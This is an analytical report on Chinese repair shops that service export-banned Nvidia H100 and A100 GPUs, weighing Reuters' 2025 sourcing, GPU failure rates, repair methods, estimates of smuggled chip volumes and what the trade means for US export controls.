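# Chinese repair shops for smuggled Nvidia H100 and A100 chips: the 2025 reports and what they show

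## What did Reuters find in Shenzhen in July 2025?

Reuters reported on 24 July 2025, in *Repairs of Banned Nvidia GPUs Surge in China*, that about a dozen small companies in China repair Nvidia AI chips that the United States has barred from export to the country. Two of these companies, both in Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China, were sources for the report. One repairs up to 500 chips a month, and the other says it can repair up to 200. Both say they mostly work on the H100, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. Reuters took the trade's rapid growth as support for the view that smugglers had brought in a significant number of chips.

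The strength of that inference depends partly on which chips the shops were repairing, because some Nvidia AI chips are in China legally. It also depends on how reliable the two unnamed businesses' own numbers are.

### Which chips were legal in China, and when

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games. GPUs also suit AI because the core of AI work is multiplying grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* A data-center GPU is a heavy-duty version that runs in racks of servers, often eight to a server. The A100 dates from 2020 and its successor, the H100, from 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled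 every 1.43 years. At that pace, a new chip is about 2.6 times as fast as one from two years earlier.

For smuggling, the legal difference between the A100 and the H100 matters more than the difference in speed. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for any future export to China of the A100, the "forthcoming" H100, or any system containing them. The reason given was the risk of military use, according to the Nvidia filing quoted in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (Mejia, 2022). Nvidia announced the requirement on 31 August, and most accounts, including Reuters', date the ban to September. The requirement came in an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. BIS rarely uses such letters, according to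 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022).

When the letter arrived, the A100 had been on the market for over two years, so an A100 under repair in Shenzhen in 2025 may have been bought legally and worn out. The timing supports this, since industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. A chip sold in 2021 would therefore need repair between about 2023 and 2026. The H100 was not yet on sale when the letter arrived, so an H100 in mainland China is much stronger evidence of smuggling.

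It falls a little short of proof, because the 2022 restriction was a licence requirement and a licensed H100 is possible in principle. Nvidia also said on 1 September 2022 that the US government had authorised the exports and transfers it needed to keep developing the H100, and had let it fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). A few development units may therefore have been on the mainland lawfully. The Hong Kong permission covered logistics, and diverting a chip from there to a mainland buyer without a licence would still have broken the rules.

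The A800 and H800, near-copies of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, are a bigger complication. The 2022 letter covered future Nvidia chips only if they roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of the connection between chips. Nvidia lowered the data transfer rate of the new versions below the limit of 600 gigabytes a second (Fortune, 2023). In a quarterly report of May 2023, it listed both among the products it had sold in China that did not need a licence.

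Those sales lasted until October 2023. On 17 October the US government announced a new rule that required export licences for the A800 and H800, as Nvidia (2023) told investors. The rule was based on total processing performance, so a slower connection no longer kept a chip outside the controls. It was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls applied to its data-center chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

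Reuters mentions neither variant in its article on the repair shops. They may be among the "range of other chips" that the two firms say they fix. A repairer speaking loosely might also call an H800 an H100, since the H800 is a modified H100, and nothing in the article rules that out.

Nvidia also developed the H20, a weaker GPU for China designed to comply with US limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that this chip needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the requirement, could not ship a further $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. In July, shortly before the repair story appeared, the government agreed to let sales resume, and it issued the first licences in August.

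| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence | What a unit on a repair bench in July 2025 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | From 2020 until 26 August 2022 | An old legal purchase or a smuggled chip |
| H100 | Never | Very probably a smuggled chip |
| A800, H800 | After the 2022 restriction, until 23 October 2023 | Quite possibly a legal purchase |
| H20 | Until 9 April 2025 | Probably a legal purchase |

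### The two firms and their customers

The larger of the two firms has repaired Nvidia gaming GPUs for 15 years and took on its first AI chips in late 2024. A co-owner told Reuters that there was "really significant repair demand". Business was good enough for the owners to create a separate company for these orders. The new company repairs up to 500 chips a month and has a room with space for 256 servers, where staff simulate the conditions of a customer's data center to check that repairs have worked.

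The other firm used to rent out GPUs and moved into repairs during 2025, for reasons Reuters does not give. The firm says it can repair 200 chips a month, which is its capacity rather than the number it actually repairs. Both firms' figures cover Nvidia AI chips in general, so neither is a count of H100s or of smuggled chips. The article gives no share more specific than "predominantly".

People pay to repair chips that are three or four years old partly because the chips wear out. Industry sources said that some of the H100s and A100s in China had been processing data around the clock for years, and that failures were rising as a result. In other countries, Nvidia will usually replace a faulty GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so even owners whose GPUs fail in the first year have to go to an independent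 shop.

The H20, the legal substitute, was expensive and poorly suited to some buyers' work. Industry sources put the likely price of a server with eight H20s at more than 1 million yuan (about $139,400), while the larger repair firm charges at most 20,000 yuan to fix a GPU. Training a large language model means adjusting it as it processes enormous quantities of text, which takes a great deal of computation. Inference, which is running a finished model to answer users, depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. Nvidia aimed the H20 at inference and gave it more memory bandwidth. Firms that train models would therefore probably rather repair a broken H100 than replace it with an H20. Reuters adds that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had released AI chips of its own, but they were less powerful.

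Ageing hardware is a better explanation for the boom than the H20's three months off the legal market, because the larger firm began repairing AI chips in late 2024, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. Ageing also means that a surge in repairs need not reflect a surge in smuggling at the same time, since a chip that broke in early 2025 could have entered China in 2023 or before.

Smuggling was still going on. Traders told Reuters that customers were turning to the B200, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip, and that a server with eight of them cost more than 3 million yuan.

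Reuters also reports that tenders, the public notices by which official bodies invite bids or record purchases, have shown that the Chinese government and military have bought banned Nvidia chips. The tenders deserve some weight because they are the article's only evidence of banned chips in China that does not come from people in the trade. But Reuters gives no number, date or buyer for the tenders, and it does not connect them with the repair shops. They support the claim that banned chips reach official users, but they do not show who sends chips to Shenzhen for repair. Reuters identifies no customer of either firm.

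### How strong is the sourcing?

Buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China, but the sources asked Reuters to withhold their names because they did not want to draw scrutiny from American or Chinese authorities. As a result, outsiders cannot look up either company or ask it for records.

The count of "around a dozen" firms comes from the same two companies. People in a small trade probably know their competitors, so the figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, but it is an estimate by insiders, and Reuters describes no directory or business register behind it. The article gives no details about the other ten or so firms, such as their locations, their volumes or the chips they accept.

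The monthly volumes are upper limits, so "up to 500" could mean 500 in the best month and 150 in an ordinary one. The figures are probably inflated, since a repair business that advertises on social media has good reason to look large. Fear of the authorities would be a reason to understate them, though a firm seriously worried about attention could have declined to give a number.

Reuters attributes the description of the test room to the company's advertising, and the article mentions no visit. The advertisement says the room can hold 256 servers, which is better evidence of its size than of how much equipment the company has. At the price quoted for an H20 server, 256 of them would cost more than 250 million yuan (about $36 million), an unusually large sum for a boutique repair shop.

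A separate investigation by the hardware-review outlet GamersNexus supports part of Reuters' account. GamersNexus investigated across Asia and released its findings as a video in August 2025. The written version, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), describes independent repair shops in China that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. It is therefore fairly certain that the trade exists, but the figures of 500, 200 and a dozen still come only from Reuters' two firms.

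### What later retellings added

The story spread quickly, and the number of articles about it can falsely suggest independent confirmation. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* is the Reuters text under another headline. Other outlets rewrote it, and several of their versions make firmer claims or give more detail than the original.

Reuters places only its two sources in Shenzhen. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* changes Reuters' "around a dozen" firms to "at least a dozen" and places them all in the city. That article and Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* both describe a facility with 256 servers, while Reuters described a room with space for that many.

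Some coverage also made the military connection sound stronger than Reuters had. Profit's *China’s underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans* reprinted the Reuters text but added a subheading attributing the surge in demand partly to "military-linked buyers". *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (Chivers, 2025) described the government and military as "among the customers". That is fair if it means customers for smuggled chips, but a reader could easily take it to mean customers of the repair shops, for which Reuters offers no evidence. Techzine understated the connection, describing the purchases in the tenders as official bodies "showing interest".

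Other outlets also added to or changed Reuters' figures and repair methods. In *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*, TechRadar calculated the "tens of thousands" of chips a year itself by applying the larger firm's top monthly figure to all twelve or so firms, although the only other firm with a known figure repairs at most 200 a month. Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* mentions re-melting solder and replacing high-bandwidth memory, which the Reuters article does not, and combines the two firms' separate price lists into one. Zafar's *Booming China NVIDIA AI GPU Repair Shops Charge As Much As $2,400* understates the top price, which Reuters put at $2,800. The black-market prices for whole chips in TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* do not come from Reuters.

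No English- or Chinese-language outlet appears to have gone back to the two firms in 2026, so it is unknown whether they grew, closed or moved on to newer chips. The closest later evidence is about the price of old hardware. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. At those prices, a broken A100 is more worth repairing than it was in July 2025, so the repair trade has probably continued. However, if the servers really are five years old, they date from when Nvidia could still sell the A100 in China without a licence.

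## How do these chips fail, and who can repair them?

Nvidia sells the A100 and H100 as a card that plugs into an ordinary server slot and as a module, called SXM, that shares a large baseboard with other modules, usually eight in all. In both forms, the "chip" is a small circuit board whose parts can fail separately. A package at the centre holds the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the data the processor is working on. Power circuits around the package convert the server's supply into the low voltage and very high current that the processor needs. Connectors join the board to its power source, the server and the other GPUs, and a heatsink removes heat.

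Many faults in these chips never reach a repair shop because a restart clears them. An error is a fault that the GPU or its driver software records, and the program may keep running despite it. An interrupted job is a program that has stopped, and its operators can often restart it on the same hardware. Only broken boards, which still do not work after a restart, a reset and a reboot, bring repair shops much work.

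### How often do the chips break?

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed the logs of the 1,056 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The logs covered 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The researchers counted 16,642 critical errors and linked 4,322 failed jobs to GPU errors, but Delta's operators replaced only six GPUs.

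Four of the six failed chips were A100s that would no longer start, or about 0.4% of the A100s a year. The other two were H100s with memory faults, or about 0.8% of the H100s a year. Because the H100 rate is based on only two failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

Memory was the H100's weak point. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100s as on the A100s. They occurred on average once every 88,768 hours (about 10 years) per H100 and once every 283,271 hours (about 32 years) per A100. The main reason is probably that Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory each and its A100s only 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only about a quarter shorter on the H100s. Many A100s have 80 gigabytes, the same as a standard H100, so the gap may well be smaller in Chinese data centers. The ratio is also based on only 34 errors on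 the A100s and 24 on the H100s.

Even an uncorrectable memory error seldom ruins the chip. Both models have spare rows of memory and can switch one in for a faulty row at the next reset. If that fails, the GPU can close the affected program and stop using the bad part of its memory. Cui and colleagues found that these measures handled 92% of the uncorrectable errors on the H100s. The H100s were more reliable than the A100s in other respects. The A100s logged 3,857 errors in an onboard control processor, compared with three on the H100s, and 1,922 errors in NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, compared with none on the H100s.

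Memory was also the most common cause of failure in a much larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory accounted for 22.9%, faulty computation in the GPU for 7.4% and system cooling for 0.3%. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces figures from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which memory errors make up 38.9% of failures.

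The number of interruptions is a poor guide to the number of broken boards, though. Some of Meta's interruptions came from a firmware bug in storage drives, unrelated to the GPU. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites findings that a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Even the remaining failures include faults that a reset would clear.

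Meta's job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, and every interruption attributed to GPU memory or computation meant one GPU had permanently failed, about 3.3% of the GPUs would be lost each year. The real figure is probably lower, since many of those GPUs will have recovered.

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, citing IBM for the claim that 2–5% of nodes have hardware failures each month. The original paper, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024), gives about 2% a month as the average over two years and 5% as the worst case. Those figures count crashes of whole servers, each with eight GPUs. The main cause was failure of the baseboard that holds the GPUs, but some crashes came from ordinary memory sticks that IBM's staff could swap themselves. If one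 bad GPU caused each crash, 2% of servers a month would be about 3% of GPUs a year. This is only a rough upper limit, because some GPU failures slow a server down without crashing it.

The most common fault IBM saw was a slowdown in the link between the GPU and the rest of the server, and a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time.

A permanent failure rate of roughly 0.5% to 3% a year seems reasonable for well-run clusters outside China. Reuters' sources say a GPU lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a far higher rate. Chips in China may well break more often than Delta's, which were in use only about half the time, but a gap this large suggests that the sources were also counting minor repairs or speaking imprecisely.

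### What can a small workshop fix?

The Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg lists the usual services: testing software, repairing fans, diagnosing and repairing circuit-board and memory faults, and replacing broken parts. Shilov, in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, reasons that the shops can probably also replace capacitors and power transistors, fix damaged pins and resolder GPU packages. He infers from the fan repairs that they service cards, but this does not follow, because Nvidia's A100 and H100 cards have no fans and rely on the server's.

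Reuters does not describe the steps of a repair, but accounts of work on similar hardware show how one probably proceeds, starting with software. Nvidia's driver records faults under numbered codes, which Lablup sorts by remedy. After a memory error that the GPU has contained, restarting the program is enough. If the onboard control processor stops responding, the GPU needs a reset, and if the server can no longer reach the GPU, the server needs a reboot. A chip that still shows the same fault after these steps goes to a workbench.

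The technician looks for visible damage and measures electrical resistance across the board. A reading near zero between a power line and ground points to a short circuit, often in a capacitor or power transistor. A competent workshop can replace these cheap, standard parts. It can also repair connectors. 3DTested's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes how an independent technician revived an H200, a close relative of the H100, after someone bent the pins of its power connector.

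Bad solder joints take more skill to repair. A large chip sits on a grid of tiny solder balls, which can crack. In reballing, the technician heats the chip until the solder melts, lifts it off, cleans it, replaces the solder balls and solders it back on. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* describes such a repair on a gaming card that powered on but would not start up. A memory test pointed to one chip, and the card started again after the technician reballed that chip.

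That method does not work on the H100's memory. A gaming card's memory chips sit separately on the board, but the memory stacks on an A100 or H100 share a package with the processor. Replacing one would take equipment closer to a chip-packaging factory's than a repair shop's, so the H100's most characteristic fault is among the hardest for a small workshop to fix. A shop that offers to repair "memory faults" on an H100 may be resoldering the whole package or swapping it for one from another board.

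A shop needs a donor package to replace a dead processor or memory stack, and a donor board to replace a badly cracked one. raqeemtech's *RTX 3080 Ti Resurrected* (2026), a blog summary of a repair video, describes a Chinese shop that moved a gaming card's processor to a new board because the old board was beyond repair. A shop could use the same technique to make one working H100 from two dead ones, if one had a sound package and the other had a sound board.

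GamersNexus offers independent evidence that Chinese shops do this kind of work. The repairers its team met salvage parts from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One repairer called removing and reballing a GPU "the easy part", according to a transcript of the GamersNexus film. The team also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the processors to companies in China, a possible source of parts for the shops.

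The extra memory suggests much of this work was on gaming cards, where the memory chips are separate from the GPU. GamersNexus counts the RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards among the export-controlled GPUs, so its "banned GPUs" may not be H100s. Its visits are good evidence that these repair skills exist, but weaker evidence of how often anyone uses them on data-center chips.

The last step is to test the GPU under load, since a weak solder joint may hold at room temperature and fail when the chip heats up. The larger Shenzhen firm uses its server room for this. A useful test would run the GPU at full power for hours, alongside others, while staff watch its temperature and error log.

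### Repair or replace?

The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault, and the other charges about 10% of the GPU's original selling price. Their prices are consistent for an expensive chip, because $2,800 is 10% of $28,000, which is close to the $30,000 that 3DTested gives for an H200.

If the customer pays whether or not the repair works, a repair is worth the money when the fee is less than the price of a replacement multiplied by the chance of success. The table applies this rule to the top fee of $2,800. It divides server prices by eight, assuming each server holds eight GPUs, so the price per GPU includes a share of the rest of the machine.

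| Replacement | Price per GPU | Chance of success at which a $2,800 repair breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| H20, July 2025 | About $17,400 | 16% |
| B200, July 2025 | About $52,300 | 5% |
| A100, before prices tripled | Up to about $3,400 | 82% |
| A100, June 2026 | Up to about $10,250 | 27% |
| B300, November 2026 | Up to about $425,000 | Under 1% |

The A100 prices come from James. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports B300 servers at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. The B200 and B300 are much faster than an H100, so the H20 is a fairer comparison. Repair is worth the money compared with buying an H20, even if only one attempt in six succeeds. Reuters gives no success rate and does not say whether the shops charge for failed repairs.

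Before the price rise, an A100 owner facing the highest repair fee would have done nearly as well to buy another used A100, but by June 2026 repair was clearly the better choice. Idle time strengthens the case for repair, because a training job that needs all eight GPUs in a server cannot run on seven.

Elsewhere, most owners don't face this choice at first because Nvidia's usual warranty lasts three years. At IBM, the vendor fixed or replaced most of the failed GPU systems, and Gershon and colleagues kept about 10% of their servers in reserve to fill in for failed ones. The warranty matters more for the H100 than for the A100, because an A100 bought legally in China before the August 2022 restriction would have been at or near the end of a three-year warranty by July 2025.

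Owners of restricted chips also have no easy way to get rid of a bad unit. In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Without a warranty, the owner of a smuggled H100 can't return a chip that keeps failing and may send it for repair several times.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic claim is hard to reconcile with the prices, at least for a single broken H100, but the technical claim is stronger. Independent shops have no official supply of replacement packages and boards, so they depend on salvaged parts to repair the most serious faults.

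## How many smuggled chips does the repair trade imply?

In principle, the number of repairs can show how many chips are in use. If owners send in 20% of their chips each year and the shops repair 1,000, there must be about 5,000 chips. The general formula is:

installed base = repairs per year ÷ repair rate

The installed base is the number of chips in use at a given time, and the repair rate is the share of them that owners send for repair in a year. Dividing the number of chips sent for repair in a year by the repair rate gives the installed base. Reuters reported some information about both inputs but did not do this calculation. Both inputs are too weak to support an estimate, so the figures that follow are only an illustration.

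### From repairs to chips

The two Shenzhen firms can together repair 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. Reuters' "around a dozen" firms would include about ten others of unknown size. If each of those could repair 200 chips a month, the capacity of the smaller known firm, the whole trade could repair 32,400 a year. TechRadar assumed that all twelve firms matched the larger one's 500 a month, which gives 72,000 a year.

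The only figure from inside the trade for estimating the repair rate is in a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, which says a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. In a fleet of mixed ages, half the chips would need repair each year if they last two years, and a fifth if they last five.

| Repairs per year | Basis | Chips in use if half need repair each year | Chips in use if a fifth do |
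|---|---|---|---|
| 8,400 | The two known firms, at capacity | 16,800 | 42,000 |
| 32,400 | Those two, plus ten firms at 200 a month | 64,800 | 162,000 |
| 72,000 | Twelve firms at 500 a month | 144,000 | 360,000 |

The highest result is 21 times the lowest, and most of that spread comes from the unknown size of the other ten firms.

### Which way do the assumptions err?

The monthly volumes are the shops' maximum capacity, so estimates based on them overstate the size of the fleet. If the shops run at half capacity on average, every result in the table halves. Repeat visits also inflate the estimates. The two-to-five-year figure is how long a chip runs before it needs repair, but a chip with a badly resoldered package may be back within weeks, and the shop will probably count it as another job.

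The shops also repair legally bought chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts the country's legal purchases at about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Even without the H20s, that is 435,000 chips. Yearly figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, imply that roughly 300,000 smuggled chips had arrived by mid-2025, if smuggling was steady that year.

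If legal and smuggled chips broke equally often, the shops would probably see more legal ones, but the two firms say they mostly see H100s. That may be true, because H100s are worth more than A100s, so their owners have more reason to repair them. But some of the chips they call H100s may be H800s.

Other errors make the fleet look too small. Some broken chips never reach an independent shop, because large operators may employ their own technicians and other owners may strip dead boards for parts. If shops receive only half of the broken chips, the real fleet is twice the formula's estimate.

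The age of the chips probably matters more. Converting the lifetime rate to a yearly rate works only if the chips are of all ages, and most smuggled H100s were fairly new. ChinaTalk reasons that large-scale smuggling began in 2024, because Chinese buyers could legally get chips nearly as good until late 2023. Most smuggled H100s would then have been in use for less than 19 months when Reuters published its report, and few chips that last two to five years would have failed by then. If only 5% needed repair that year, 32,400 repairs would imply 648,000 chips.

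Measured failure rates also suggest a larger fleet. At 3% a year, the top of the range for well-run clusters outside China, repairs at the two known firms alone would imply 280,000 chips. Twelve firms each repairing 500 chips a month, or 72,000 a year in total, would imply 2.4 million. That is about as many Nvidia AI chips, including H20s, as China had acquired by the end of 2025, if ChinaTalk's figure for legal purchases is added to Epoch AI's for smuggled chips. A total of 72,000 repairs a year is therefore hard to believe, unless many of the jobs are minor ones such as software tests.

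These errors do not fully cancel out. Suppose the shops run at half capacity, 60% of their jobs are on smuggled chips, and a quarter of those jobs are repeat visits. The two firms' total then falls from 8,400 repairs to about 1,900, and the 32,400 figure falls to about 7,300. A repair rate of 20% would imply 9,500 and 36,000 smuggled chips, while a rate of 3% would imply 63,000 and 243,000.

### What do other methods suggest?

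Researchers have also estimated smuggling from sales, court cases and customs records, but they do not all count the same thing. Some count chips, so an old A100 and a new B200 each count as one. Others use H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity, here by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. An A100 is about 0.3 of an H100 on this scale and a B200 about 2.5. Some figures cover one year and others are totals, whereas the repair formula gives the number of chips in use in mid-2025.

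The lowest figure, about 25,000 restricted chips in China, comes from two Biden administration officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. In July 2025 Bloomberg examined investment approvals, bidding papers and company disclosures and found plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in new data centers in China's western desert, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000.

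The officials had presumably seen intelligence that outsiders had not. But the Biden administration left office in January 2025, so their information may have been six months old. No published calculation supports their number.

Many small sellers could also account for a large total. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, mostly through such sellers. Two years earlier, they had seen only a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They raised their estimate after journalists reported much larger orders.

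The researchers mainly estimate the total by multiplying the number of vendors by how many chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors, and the researchers found a similar number by searching Chinese marketplaces, so they used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each vendor sells an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor a year, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. They also assumed a 20% chance that smugglers used a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each front would order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China.

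The estimate is weakest on sales per vendor. Grunewald and Fist say news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips a year, and at that rate 70 vendors would sell only 14,000, fewer than the officials' 25,000. The median of 140,000 depends on some vendors regularly handling much larger orders, like the single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that journalists have described. Allowing for such vendors is reasonable because a big smuggler has little need to advertise, but journalists are also more likely to write about big orders.

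As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist found 132 online listings for banned chips, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They reached that total by assuming that every listing had the average stock of the few that stated one. Some listings may also be fake, and Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Smuggling probably grew in 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in about three months, after the US government restricted the H20 in April. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s, assuming that just over half were B200s. If that is right, nearly as many chips arrived in one quarter as the officials thought were in the whole country. Multiplying the figure by four would probably overstate the total for 2025, because buyers had more reason to turn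 to smugglers while they couldn't buy the H20 legally.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total number of chips smuggled through 2025. For the first, it listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted on the way to other countries, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracted an allowance for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scaled up the result, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. It based that share on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

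For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by average sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist did, and added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The median of the combined estimates is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The list of diverted chips relies heavily on two cases, which account for nearly 90% of its computing capacity. One is the prosecution over servers made by the US company Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but their absence from those sites does not prove it. The detection rate is also close to a guess. If half of all smuggling is detected rather than a quarter, the first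 estimate roughly halves.

ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by adding the median of a simulation for 2025 to the CNAS estimate for 2024. It counted all 140,000 of the 2024 chips as H100s, but the CNAS model includes many A100s, so Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100-equivalents. A single news story, the Supermicro case, raised the simulation's median from 240,000 to 312,000.

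| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Biden officials | Total, reported July 2025 | About 25,000 | Not given |
| Financial Times, converted by Epoch AI | About three months of 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 only | 140,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |

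The last three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used the same range for the number of vendors that year and nearly the same range for their sales. If CNAS was wrong about the typical vendor, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

Customs records are a more independent check. In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the $31,000 to $42,000 a chip implied by the Supermicro and Financial Times figures, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 75,000 to 100,000 chips.

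Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because two customs offices can record the same goods differently, for instance when a shipment passes through a third country. But some smugglers label their chips as tea or toys, and those shipments would not appear in the server figures at all. The gap is consistent with many tens of thousands of chips being smuggled on this one route, which makes a national total of 25,000 look low.

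Researchers can document far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments made between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and it says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

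### Can repairs help choose between the estimates?

None of these estimates appears to use repair data. The evidence Epoch AI lists consists of alleged diversions, brokers and sales. Grunewald and Fist mention maintenance only as a possible sign of smuggling, since a front company that has sent its chips to China would ask its suppliers for suspiciously little maintenance.

The volume of repairs is weak evidence against the lowest estimate, 25,000 restricted chips in China. If 3% of those broke each year, shops would receive only 750 broken chips a year, or about 60 a month. That is far too little work for one shop that repairs up to 500 a month, let alone for a dozen shops. But the shops also repair legal chips and do minor jobs. At the failure rates Reuters' sources imply, 25,000 chips would need 5,000 to 12,500 repairs a year, enough to keep the two known firms busy.

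The higher estimates are even harder to tell apart. If 32,400 repairs a year were all on smuggled chips, the annual repair rate would be 23% for a fleet of 140,000 and about 11% for a fleet of 300,000. Nobody knows the real repair rate in China well enough to say which fleet size is more likely. A shop's job records, with the model and serial number of each chip, would help a great deal by separating H100s from legal chips and showing how often the same chip came back.

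Repair shops are better evidence that smuggled chips stay in use in China than online listings, which may be fake, or reports of diverted chips, which may never reach the country. A broken H100 in a Shenzhen workshop has reached China, and its owner is willing to pay thousands of yuan to keep using it. The repairs are also relevant to ChinaTalk's estimate, which does not subtract burnt-out chips and leaves open how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix the company's hardware.

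How much the shops add to China's computing capacity depends on the same unknown failure rate. If 20% of chips broke each year and nobody repaired them, only about half would still work after three years. If 3% broke each year, about 91% would still work, so repairs would add little.

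## What does the repair trade mean for US export controls?

Nvidia responded to the repair story by saying that using restricted products without approved support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". If that were true, export controls would be partly self-enforcing, because a smuggled chip would soon be worth little to its owner. The argument's premises are that data-center GPUs need continuing support and that only Nvidia and its authorised partners can provide it.

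### Can owners manage without Nvidia?

Some GPUs break, and even working ones need drivers, firmware (the software built into the hardware) and people who can trace faults. Buyers can get at least part of the hardware support they need from independent shops in Shenzhen, which test and repair circuit boards.

The shops can't replace everything Nvidia offers, because they lack official spare parts and don't write firmware. An owner can stay on an old firmware version but will miss later fixes. Firmware bugs can interrupt large training jobs, as one in the storage drives did at Meta.

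Help with large clusters matters most to owners who run one job across thousands of GPUs. An owner with a single eight-GPU server hardly needs it, and a company as large as ByteDance has its own engineers. The lack of support probably hurts mid-sized buyers, such as a start-up with a few hundred smuggled chips and a small staff.

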